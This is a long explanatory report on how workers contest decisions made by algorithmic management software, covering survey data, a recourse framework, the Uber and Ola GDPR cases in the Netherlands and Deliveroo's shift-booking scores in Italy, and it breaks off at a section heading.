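# Contesting decisions made by algorithmic managers: what workers' experience shows about recourse against AI

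## What algorithmic management is, and what it takes to contest a decision

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate, pay and discipline workers, fully or partly replacing managers in these tasks. Researchers first used the term for ride-hailing and delivery platforms, where one company directs thousands of drivers or couriers through a phone app. It now also covers warehouses, shops, call centres and offices. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it as software that "may include" AI, so software that only applies a fixed rule, such as locking an account after three missed shifts, would also qualify.

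Workers who think such a decision is wrong can appeal to the company, demand the data behind it, sue, or bargain over the rule through a union. Some instead game the software, changing their behaviour or inputs to get a better result without openly challenging the decision. Their experiences are some of the earliest evidence of how people fare when they dispute automated decisions that affect their livelihoods.

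### What the software does

Assigning tasks means choosing who gets the next order, parcel or phone call. Scheduling means deciding who works when, and for how many hours. Monitoring means recording location, speed, idle time or the tone of a call, and rating turns those records into a score or rank. Setting pay includes both the fee for each job and any bonuses. Discipline ranges from an automatic warning to deactivation, which means blocking a worker's platform account, temporarily or permanently, so that they can't get work there.

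These functions use one another's results, which makes any decision harder to challenge. A faulty location record can lower a courier's reliability score, and the lower score can push the courier down the queue for booking shifts, so the courier gets worse shifts and earns less. If the courier complains about the shifts, the company can truthfully answer that the booking system followed the score, even though the original error was in the location record.

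The functions also raise different kinds of dispute. Disputes about monitoring are usually about facts, such as where a courier was at ten past eight. Disputes about rating are more often about how to weigh the facts, such as whether refusing an order should count against a courier who did so because the road was icy. Assignment is even harder to contest because it involves a comparison between couriers. The order that one courier didn't get went to another, and perhaps nobody can point to a mistake.

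### How common it is

Surveys of managers report much higher use of algorithmic management than surveys of workers do. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90% said their firm had adopted at least one of 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for the four European countries was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. These figures include any firm with at least one such tool, however few of its staff the tool covers. The definition is also broad enough to include software that collects data on workers without processing it, and the OECD attributes the high totals to that breadth. Adoption of evaluation tools alone was 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across the countries surveyed, adoption was 14% for tools that sanction poor performance,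 which are the most likely to lead to appeals, and 23% for tools that reward good performance.

The European Commission's Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 covered small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up, but not the largest employers. It found that 42% already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. The 42% includes companies that don't use these tools to manage staff, and the most common use was customer service. Press accounts differ on the base of the figures for particular uses. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) presents the 36% for monitoring performance and productivity as a share of all the companies interviewed, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents it as a share of the companies that use the tools. Only the second base is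 consistent with the other figures, because 47% named customer service as a use and only 42% of all companies use the tools at all. On that base, about 15% of the surveyed companies monitor performance with these tools, and about 13% use them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. Europe Data's *Close to two thirds of European SMEs already use or plan to use AI* (2026) also reports that 61% of the companies using AI said it helps them take decisions.

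In the same survey, 90% of companies said that people take the decisions, and the fully automated share was 2%. This matters legally because the EU's data protection rules grant certain rights only when a decision is solely automated, meaning that no human has a real influence on the outcome. But the employers' answers should not settle whether a human has that influence, because a supervisor who spends a few seconds approving each of the software's recommendations, and never rejects one, would probably also be counted as a person taking decisions.

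The best source on workers in the EU is *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. In Eurofound's 2024 survey, 19% of employees reported that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their hours. Among all workers, the shares are 17%, 16% and 10%, according to Eurofound's *A new world of work*. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites a far higher figure from the same survey, that algorithmic management affects 42.3% of EU workers. The three shares for all workers add up to 43%, so the EPRS figure is possible only if almost nobody is subject to two of these functions at once, which is hard to believe, or if it uses a wider definition.

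American workers also report less algorithmic management than their managers do. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that around a third of working adults report automated management of their tasks and schedules. This is lower than the OECD's 90% partly because the OECD counted firms rather than people. Another reason may be that some workers don't know about these systems, which also means they can't contest them. In UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a trade-union survey whose respondents worked mostly in information technology and telecommunications, 34% did not know whether their workplace used such tools.

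### Contestability, and two meanings of recourse

Contestability is the degree to which a person affected by a decision can challenge it and get the decision or the rule behind it changed. Recourse is the practical route for challenging a decision, getting a hearing and obtaining a remedy. A company that offers an appeal form but rejects every appeal has a route on paper and very little contestability.

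The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argued that American proposals for regulating AI relied too heavily on governing whole systems in advance, through measures such as audits and impact assessments. They also wanted individuals to have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition that an authority must give people a fair hearing when it takes something important from them. They sorted the possible designs along two axes, from precise rules ("answer within 14 days") to open standards ("offer a fair opportunity to object"), and from procedure alone to procedure backed by substantive rights. With procedure alone, a courier may get a prompt and courteous hearing and still lose, because the contract lets the platform suspend anyone it likes. A substantive right, such as a ban on suspending people for refusing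 orders, gives the courier grounds on which to win.

A serious objection to relying on individual rights of this kind is that they leave the work of finding errors to the person with the least time and information, and favour people who are confident, persistent and fluent in the language of the form. But an audit checks how a system performs on average, so it is unlikely to reveal that one courier's phone loses its signal beside one building. Kaminski and Urban proposed the right as an addition to systemic regulation, so the objection applies mainly to adopting the right alone.

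*Conceptualising Contestability*, by the computing researchers Henrietta Lyons, Eduardo Velloso and Tim Miller (2021), analyses submissions from people and organisations on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics, which listed contestability among its core principles. The respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they generally treated it as a protection for individuals and described processes similar to the ways people already contest human decisions. The paper separates several questions that a designer has to settle: what people may contest, who may bring the challenge, who is accountable, and what form the review takes. Each of these is disputed in workplaces. A company may accept appeals against a suspension but refuse them against the score that caused it. It may hear the worker but not the union. It may blame the vendor that supplied the software. Its review may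 look at the case afresh, or only confirm that the program ran as designed. The submissions are opinions about what contestability should be, so they cannot show which designs work.

Machine-learning researchers use a similar word for something else. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, defined recourse as a person's ability to get the desired outcome from a fixed model by changing inputs within their control. Put formally, a model f gives an unfavourable result for a person with data x. The task is to find the cheapest change a, among the changes that this person could really make, for which f(x + a) is favourable. Income can go into a; age cannot. This is now usually called algorithmic recourse, and the contrast with an appeal is plain from an example of each:

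- Appeal: "I did deliver that order, and your location record is wrong, so lift the suspension."
- Algorithmic recourse: "Accept five more orders in every hundred and your score will clear the threshold for early shift booking."

An appeal is a review of whether the decision was wrong. Algorithmic recourse takes the decision and the model as given and identifies what the person could change to get a different result. This is useful advice if the rule is reasonable, but if the rule is the problem, it just explains how to comply. The courier who refused orders on icy roads learns only that refusing them loses points. The same information also helps people game the system, so companies have a motive to keep their thresholds secret, which makes appeals harder to argue.

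### Seven elements of recourse, and a suspended courier

Effective recourse has seven elements: notice, reasons, access to evidence, a reviewer who can change the outcome, a deadline, a remedy, and a way to change the underlying rule. An invented case shows what each does.

Dana delivers meals for an app five evenings a week and earns about €90 an evening. One Friday the app refuses Dana's login and displays only that the account is suspended for violating platform rules. Dana does not know why. The software flags any delivery that a courier marks as complete more than 150 metres from the customer's address, and three flags within thirty days lock the account. Dana's three flags came from deliveries to the same tower block, where the phone's location signal drifts.

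Dana has notice of the decision because a locked account is obvious. If the penalty had been fewer orders, Dana might have assumed it was a quiet week and never complained. Good notice also includes instructions for objecting and, where safety allows, comes before the decision takes effect. Dana's notice came at the start of a Friday shift, when the evening's earnings were already lost.

Dana isn't given the reasons, only a category, "violating platform rules", that could cover fraud, lateness, rudeness or a borrowed account. Dana remembers a customer who complained about a spilled drink and writes a long apology, but the spill has no bearing on the case. An adequate statement of reasons would identify the rule, the three deliveries and the fact the software relied on. Some companies may be unable to provide one. The OECD found that 27% of managers who use these tools said they couldn't follow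 the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

Even if Dana learns the reason, it is still only the company's assertion. Dana also needs access to the evidence that could refute it, such as the location trace, the timestamps and the photographs of bags on doorsteps, all of which are on the company's servers. In some places a worker can make a data access request, a legal demand that a company hand over the personal data it holds on the person asking. Without the trace, Dana has only a personal account to set against the company's records, and the party with records tends to win.

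An appeal also depends on the person who reads it. Meaningful human intervention is review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to overturn the software's output, and all four are necessary. If a support agent sees the same three flags on a screen and cannot remove them, the appeal merely repeats the decision. An agent who has full authority but only ninety seconds per case will mostly confirm the software's output. These are internal appeals, which the company that made the decision also decides, whereas a court, tribunal, regulator or arbitrator outside the company decides an independent appeal. Internal appeals are cheaper and can be faster, but the company is judging its own software. It may also be unclear who inside the company is responsible. Of the managers using these tools, 28% told the OECD that accountability for a wrong decision was unclear, a larger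 share than raised any other concern.

Dana loses about €450 each week the appeal lasts, or about €2,700 over six weeks. Long before then, Dana will have signed up with another app and stopped answering emails. A company with no deadline can therefore win without ever rejecting the appeal. Deadlines can also work against the worker. If Dana has seven days to appeal and the company has a month to produce the location data, Dana has to appeal before the evidence arrives.

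A remedy has to undo the harm, and unlocking the account undoes only some of it. Dana won't recover the lost earnings unless the company pays them. If the three flags stay on file, one more delivery to the tower block within the thirty days will lock the account again. If the suspension lowered Dana's score, other workers will get the good shifts for weeks.

Even if all of this goes well, and the company deletes the flags and pays the money, the 150-metre rule is still in place. Next week the software could suspend another courier who delivers to the same building, and the company could go on granting exceptions indefinitely. If instead the gate had been locked, the customer had walked out to the street, and Dana really had been 200 metres away, the record would be accurate and the software would have applied the rule correctly. An appeal that covers only software errors would then fail,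 though Dana did nothing wrong. In both cases, it would help to have a way to change the rule, such as a union agreement, a regulator's order or a court ruling against the contract term. The company could also change the rule itself if it counted successful appeals and noticed that forty came from one address.

The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, make this argument about European law in general. They point out that a system can satisfy every data protection requirement and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want collective bargaining to cover the introduction and design of these systems, since workers who hear about one shortly before it is installed have no real influence on it. But bargaining is slow and sets general rules, so it would not have got Dana back to work by Saturday.

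The elements partly depend on one another. A powerful reviewer can do little for a courier who is apologising for the wrong delivery. But a courier who can't access the location trace can still be helped by a reviewer who checks it without being asked, and if a union gets the 150-metre rule abolished, no one has to appeal against its use.

### Why work is a useful test, and where it misleads

A courier may get dozens of automated offers in one evening, each with its own price, and a warehouse worker's pace can be measured all day, whereas most people apply for a mortgage only a few times in their lives. Workers can therefore compare results, notice patterns and try things out, and they have a strong reason to do so because their rent depends on the result. The company writes the rules, holds the data and can change both overnight, and the same imbalance exists wherever an institution uses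 software to make decisions about individuals. Work also has old institutions for handling disputes. Courts, labour inspectorates, data protection authorities and unions produce judgments, fines and agreements that anyone can read, whereas a refused loan or a lowered search ranking seldom leaves any record beyond an email.

That record over-represents dramatic decisions such as deactivation, and countries where the law gives workers grounds to sue. It leaves out workers who get slightly worse shifts for a year, suspect the software and quit without complaining.

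The larger reason for caution is that many of these systems are simple, consisting of scores and thresholds like the one that caught Dana. EPRS also notes that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automating their decisions. A threshold can be stated in one sentence, which a worker can understand and a judge can assess. That may not be possible for a model that has learned its own criteria from data, or for more capable AI that allocates work case by case. Successes against simple systems are therefore weak evidence about complex ones, but failures are stronger evidence. If a company will not tell a courier which three deliveries broke a 150-metre rule, the obstacle is not technical, and more advanced software gives the company no reason to disclose more.

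Employment status further complicates the comparison, because workers managed by much the same software may get different outcomes depending on their contracts. Platforms have usually classed couriers and drivers as self-employed, which in many countries leaves them with no right to claim unfair dismissal and can make it a breach of competition law to bargain jointly over pay. A warehouse employee suspended because of a score may have both rights. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive creates what the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls a "rebuttable presumption of employment", which means the platform has to prove that the person is not an employee. The directive also gives platform workers safeguards on automated decisions that, as Aloisi and De Stefano observe, do not extend to conventional employment. A courier in the EU may therefore have a stronger right to human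 review of an automated decision than a shop assistant with a permanent contract.

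## Uber and Ola in the Netherlands: drivers cut off by software

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal for what it called fraud. It told them the decision was final, and most of its messages did not describe the alleged fraud. The drivers sued under data protection law, which covers people whether or not they are employees, in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Other drivers brought related claims there against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company with a Dutch subsidiary. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824.99 million over automated suspensions, after complaints from drivers in France.

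### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software alone. For this right to apply, a court has to establish that there was a decision, that it rested solely on automated processing, and that it had legal effects or affected the person to a similar degree. Closing a driver's account easily meets the last condition, because it ends a contract and an income. Most arguments are about the word "solely". Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that European regulators also count a decision as fully automated if employees rubber-stamp the software's output.

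The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a doubtful basis at work, since a driver who needs the income can't easily refuse. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 sets no deadline for these steps. The person who intervenes may work for the company, so the article guarantees an internal appeal at most. A driver who wants an outside opinion has to go to a regulator or a court.

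The right to an explanation comes from Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of their data and, where a decision falls under Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company may therefore escape both the prohibition in Article 22 and the duty to explain if it can show that a person made the decision, as Uber tried to do.

### The 2021 rulings

The drivers won the first judgment by default because Uber did not take part in the case. In that judgment, which Zwenneblog (2022) dates to 24 February 2021, the Amsterdam District Court declared a group of deactivations solely automated. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court also ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers. The ruling became public only on 14 April. It reveals little about how Uber reached its decisions, since the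 judges had heard only the drivers' side.

By then, the same court had already ruled on three contested cases on 11 March. In two of them, drivers wanted data that would help them prove that Uber and Ola were their employers. Gellert and colleagues explain that the drivers could demand to know the logic of the companies' systems only if those systems made decisions with significant effects. The court was not persuaded that Uber's system for matching drivers and passengers had such effects. It reached the same view of Ola's systems for profiling earnings, detecting irregularities and assigning trips, although it accepted that these somewhat influenced how drivers behaved.

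Ola's penalty system, by contrast, deducted money from drivers when the software classified a ride as invalid. The court considered this significant because it affected the driver's rights under the contract. Ola had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether the deduction was correct. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier European court ruling that recognised a right to have such a decision explained.

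The third case concerned four drivers whom Uber had removed for fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that its Operational Risk team then decided. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two members of the team had to agree. The drivers did not contest Uber's account, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found that the decisions were not solely automated and denied the drivers' request for an explanation of the algorithm.

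An Uber spokesperson, quoted by the trade news site TaxiPoint, said the court had confirmed that Uber's processes "have meaningful human involvement". That overstates the ruling, because the court had accepted Uber's description, which the drivers had not challenged, without testing it. The drivers would have found it hard to challenge, since only Uber knew who had looked at their files, for how long and with what result.

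### Why the appeal judges called the review symbolic

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three cases on 4 April 2023 and ruled largely for the drivers. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, goes through the deactivation case driver by driver. Uber said that a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of the risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud.

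This procedure would have been adequate if staff had followed it, but Uber could not convince the judges that they had. For three of the four drivers, Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or asked for their side. The team worked remotely from Krakow. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's observation that Uber had not made clear the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

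WageIndicator's summary ends by stating that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which contradicts its own account of the judges' reasoning. BDK Advokati's detailed analysis reports the opposite result for three of the drivers.

Two people in Krakow may well have looked at each file, and the judges did not find otherwise. But in 2023, unlike in 2021, the drivers disputed Uber's description of the reviews, and the court expected Uber to support it with evidence. Placing the burden on the company is sensible, because workers can't prove what happened in an office they have never seen. It also gives companies a reason to record what reviewers examine and how often they reject the software's findings.

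The remaining driver lost. Uber said its staff had interviewed this driver before the deactivation. The driver did not dispute this, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber had also told the driver what conduct led to the deactivation. The interview may have been a fair hearing, but it does not show that the accusation was true. Because of the interview, the driver had no claim under Article 15 to an explanation of the fraud software.

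In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš (2023) argues that the court read Article 15 too narrowly. The article requires information about automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22, about its logic. The court took this to limit the right to fully automated decisions, but the words "at least" leave room for a wider reading. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš concedes that the provision is unclear and the court's reading understandable. Under that reading, though, a company can owe workers less explanation once it adds a real human reviewer, even if software still does most of the work of reaching the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses this gap for platform workers by also covering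 decisions that automated systems merely support.

### Small decisions that add up

The other two judgments matter more for drivers who still have their accounts. In 2021 the District Court was not persuaded that matching a driver with a passenger had a significant effect. The Court of Appeal considered Uber's pricing system as a whole. Uber applied it to every passenger, so it produced, in the words quoted by TaxiPoint, "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", which together determine a driver's income even though a single low fare is trivial.

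Uber therefore had to explain how it used drivers' data and profiles to set prices and allocate rides. Ola had to provide information about its earnings profiles and its "fraud probability scores", which it used to allocate work. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, said the judgments meant that Article 22 also covered the rating of drivers.

This reasoning helps with disputes over how rides are assigned, which are hard to bring as individual appeals. A driver can ask which factors count in the allocation without showing that a particular ride should have gone to them.

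WageIndicator reports that the court also gave Uber one month to grant the access requests or face a penalty, and found that PDF files did not meet the requirement for a structured, machine-readable format. A driver can read a PDF of a few hundred trips but can't easily calculate anything from it, and groups that study drivers' pay depend on such calculations.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", and maintained that people had decided to deactivate the drivers. It also said the rulings concerned only a few British drivers in very specific circumstances. But one of the drivers was based in Portugal, and the court's reasoning about pricing applied to a system that Uber used for every ride.

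### Trade secrets and the €584,000 penalty

Uber argued for keeping its fraud rules secret because drivers could use them to evade detection and competitors could exploit them. The concern about evasion is serious. If drivers knew that a company investigated detours of more than two kilometres, dishonest ones would presumably take detours of 1.9. Uber's argument is weaker for a driver it has already removed, who needs to know at least which trips it considered fraudulent.

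According to Metikoš, the court held that withholding all information was neither proportionate nor necessary, since the companies could disclose part of it and still protect their secrets. They had to name the factors in the decision and their respective weights "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. In the detour example, this would probably mean telling drivers that detours counted heavily and cancelled trips somewhat less, while keeping the exact thresholds secret.

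Uber still did not comply, and two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, went back to the District Court. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an account by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed the drivers, Uber had supplied further information only about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber gave no meaningful information about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software, and argued again that the decisions were not automated.

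On 5 October 2023 the court held that Uber owed the two drivers €584,000, a penalty of €4,000 a day for 146 days of non-compliance. Judge Dudok van Heel refused to cap the penalty, which would keep growing until Uber complied, and wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model".

The episode shows that a right to an explanation may do little for workers without a large financial penalty for violating it. Uber lost the legal argument in April, but two drivers had to bring another case six months later to enforce the judgment. Few people who have lost their income could do that without a union.

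### How the EU's highest court widened the right

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations bind national courts, ruled on credit scores in a case against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have been left without protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which knew how it worked, would not have counted as making a decision.

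Fraud scores at work raise a similar problem. If Krakow staff nearly always followed ERAF, a driver could argue that the fraud signal was already the decision, and wouldn't have to show what each reviewer did. It is less certain that the SCHUFA ruling extends this far, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas Uber controls both the software and the reviewers and can explain the result itself.

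In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on explanations of automated decisions in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check. The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, since most people could not understand either. Dun & Bradstreet could instead explain how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

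That resembles algorithmic recourse, the machine-learning method of finding what a person could change to get a better outcome, but the purpose here is to help the person check and contest the decision. A driver who is told "Your account would have stayed open without these two detours" knows which two trips to dispute.

The court also ruled that a company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This is better than letting the company judge its own claim to secrecy, but it requires someone to bring a case.

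### The Dutch guidance on reviewers and explanations

The Amsterdam judges had said what Uber's review lacked but not what an adequate review would involve. The AP tried to describe one in guidance on meaningful human intervention, published in July 2025 after a consultation that began in March. PPC Land (2026) reports that, under the consultation draft, intervention counts as meaningful only if reviewers have genuine authority to overrule the software and use it when warranted. The guidance also covers reviewers' working conditions, such as time pressure or a confusing screen.

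A team that has the power to clear drivers but never does so would fail the test. But the test is hard to apply from outside. A low rate of reversals may mean that reviewers are afraid to disagree with the software, or that the software is usually right. To tell which, a regulator would have to re-examine a sample of cases, or mix in some with known errors and see whether reviewers notice the errors.

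In April 2026 the AP published a second draft for comment, this time on the right to an explanation. According to PPC Land, the 31-page document covers the difference between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure. A general explanation might be that Uber's system takes detours and cancellations into account. To prepare an appeal, a driver needs a specific one that identifies the trips that led to the suspension. In survey results the AP published the same month, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

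### The €825 million fine

The fine began with a complaint on behalf of a different group of drivers, in France. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed it with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* puts the number of drivers at 171. The case went to the AP because the GDPR assigns cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment.

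The AP published its decision on 21 August 2026. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that the deactivation became permanent if ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them, which breached Article 13, the duty to inform people when collecting their data. Some press reports, including The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, date the conduct to 2020–2022, but the European Data Protection Board dates it to 2018–2022.

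Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of fraud flags. The software flagged some drivers as taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and others as accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A detour or an uncompleted trip can be a sign of fraud, but it can also have an innocent explanation, such as a closed road or a passenger who made the driver feel unsafe. Location data alone often can't show which is true, so a person would need to ask the driver.

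The GDPR caps fines of this kind at 4% of a large company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land gives Uber's 2025 turnover as about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. The fine was 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. The only larger GDPR fine has been the €1.2 billion imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring European users' data to the United States.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and disputed some of the facts behind it. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also said it had never automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. By its count, 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, a figure it cited as evidence that the practice affected few people. Uber said in a statement quoted in ABC News'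 *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It said its current safeguards included human reviews and let drivers appeal.

The figure of 126 counts only drivers who lost their accounts over ratings in a single year. It excludes drivers whom the software suspended temporarily, and the AP has not published a total for that group. The argument that the suspensions were brief is relevant to how much harm Uber did, but not to the finding that no person was involved.

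The parties also disagree about what happened to the drivers with low ratings. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would suggest that it once did. Reuters reports that Uber said it "never" did so. Both reports paraphrase Uber, so the words "no longer" are weak evidence of an admission.

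Uber's denial is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment, which held that three permanent deactivations for fraud were solely automated. Uber may use "automated" to mean that no employee took part, whereas the Court of Appeal also applied it to decisions in which employees had no demonstrable influence. The AP's case is simpler because the AP alleges that nobody took part at all, so it may be able to defend the fine without settling how much a reviewer has to do.

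Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final court decision. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines from the same French complaints: €10 million for poor transparency and €290 million for transferring drivers' data to the United States. Large GDPR fines often shrink or fail on appeal. An analysis cited by PPC Land found in May 2026 that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge.

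### A proposed change to Article 22

While these cases continue, the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, on which they are based. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws published on 19 November 2025, would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The three exceptions would remain as the permitted grounds. The main change concerns the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. Regulators currently consider automation unnecessary if the company could reasonably use a less intrusive method, such as asking an employee to decide. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

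Uber could then argue that it needs instant suspensions to perform its contracts safely. The argument has some force, because waiting for a reviewer may let fraud continue all weekend, which harms passengers and honest drivers. The amendment would keep drivers' rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision, but a human would review the suspension after it took effect instead of before. This could work reasonably well if the review happened within hours, but Article 22 sets no time limit, and the amendment would not add one.

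The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal. PPC Land still described it as a proposal in August 2026, and the AP decided the Uber case under the existing text.

### What the drivers got, and how long it took

Uber sent drivers a message saying their accounts were closed, but it came with the decision or after it. The main failure was the lack of adequate reasons. Three of the four drivers in the deactivation case were told only that they had committed fraud, and even a judgment in their favour did not promptly get them a proper explanation. Drivers had somewhat better access to evidence, because the right to a copy of one's data doesn't depend on whether a decision was automated. Even so, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) fined Uber €10 million, partly for obstacles to understanding that data. The AP's *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke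 boete aan Uber* (2023) records that Uber gave drivers its guidance notes only in English.

No reviewer inside Uber was shown to have any influence over the drivers' deactivations. The Court of Appeal did have influence, and its independence mattered because it was willing to doubt a procedure that looked sound on paper. But it ruled three to five years after the deactivations. The French drivers' complaint took six years to lead to the 2026 fine, which is still under appeal. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer a data access request, yet sets no comparable deadline for restoring an account that software has wrongly closed. The proceedings could establish that drivers had been wronged, but took too long to keep the drivers in work.

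These remedies did little to compensate drivers for lost earnings. The €584,000 was for two drivers, but it was a penalty for Uber's disobeying a court order, not a replacement for their wages. The €824.99 million, if it survives the appeal, will go to the Dutch state. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action for compensation. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* sets out a collective claim that a separate foundation has brought in the Netherlands over automated pay and ride allocation.

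The drivers had more success with the underlying policies. The European Data Protection Board states that Uber has stopped the violations, which also benefits drivers who never complained. The fine can't have caused this, because the conduct it punished had ended by 2022. The complaint, the investigation and the lawsuits in Amsterdam may have contributed, but Uber has not said why it dropped the policies.

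## Deliveroo and Glovo in Italy: ranking riders for shifts

The Uber drivers knew something had happened because their accounts stopped working. A rider in Italy whose score fell in Deliveroo's booking system kept the account but had fewer hours to choose from the next week. In December 2019, three Bologna unions belonging to CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued Deliveroo's Italian subsidiary over that system. They argued the scoring rule was discriminatory, without naming any rider who had lost work because of it.

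### How a score became working hours

The Tribunale di Bologna, the city's court, described Deliveroo's booking procedure in its order of 31 December 2020. Every Monday, Deliveroo opened a calendar in its app where riders booked sessions for the following week. The 15% of riders with the best scores could book from 11:00, the next 25% from 15:00 and everyone else from 17:00, so later groups could choose only from the sessions that were left.

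Riders were scored on reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a session but did not log in from inside the delivery zone within the first 15 minutes. Participation measured how often the rider was available at the busiest times, from 20:00 to 22:00 on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Both scores covered the last 14 days for which the rider had booked work.

Antonio Prisco, a rider and union activist from Naples who had been in all three groups, told the court that riders who could book from 11:00 got as many as 40 hours. Those who could book from 15:00 got 13 to 17 hours, and those who had to wait until 17:00 might get one or two, or none. These are one rider's estimates, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that early access gave riders more choice.

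Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, so this example is simplified. Suppose Elena and Marco have equally good records, are both just inside the top 15%, and each work 40 hours over six days a week. Marco misses one Saturday evening because he has flu or is on strike. On Monday, Elena books her shifts at 11:00 as usual. Marco's score has dropped just enough that he has to wait until 15:00, when he can find only 15 hours of work, spread over three days.

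The missed evening stays in Marco's score until 14 newer working days have replaced it. He works six days in the week he has already booked and three days a week after that, so this takes four weeks. He therefore books late on four Mondays and loses 25 hours each time, a total of 100 hours for missing one evening. If he had kept working six days a week, his score would have recovered a week sooner. A rider who fell to the 17:00 group and got one day's work a week would need about nine weeks.

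Prisco had cancelled some weekend sessions less than 24 hours in advance. His reliability then fell from 86% to 81%, and he moved from the 15:00 group to the 17:00 group. Deliveroo denied that late cancellations affected the scores, although its website warned riders that they could.

### Why treating all absences alike was discriminatory

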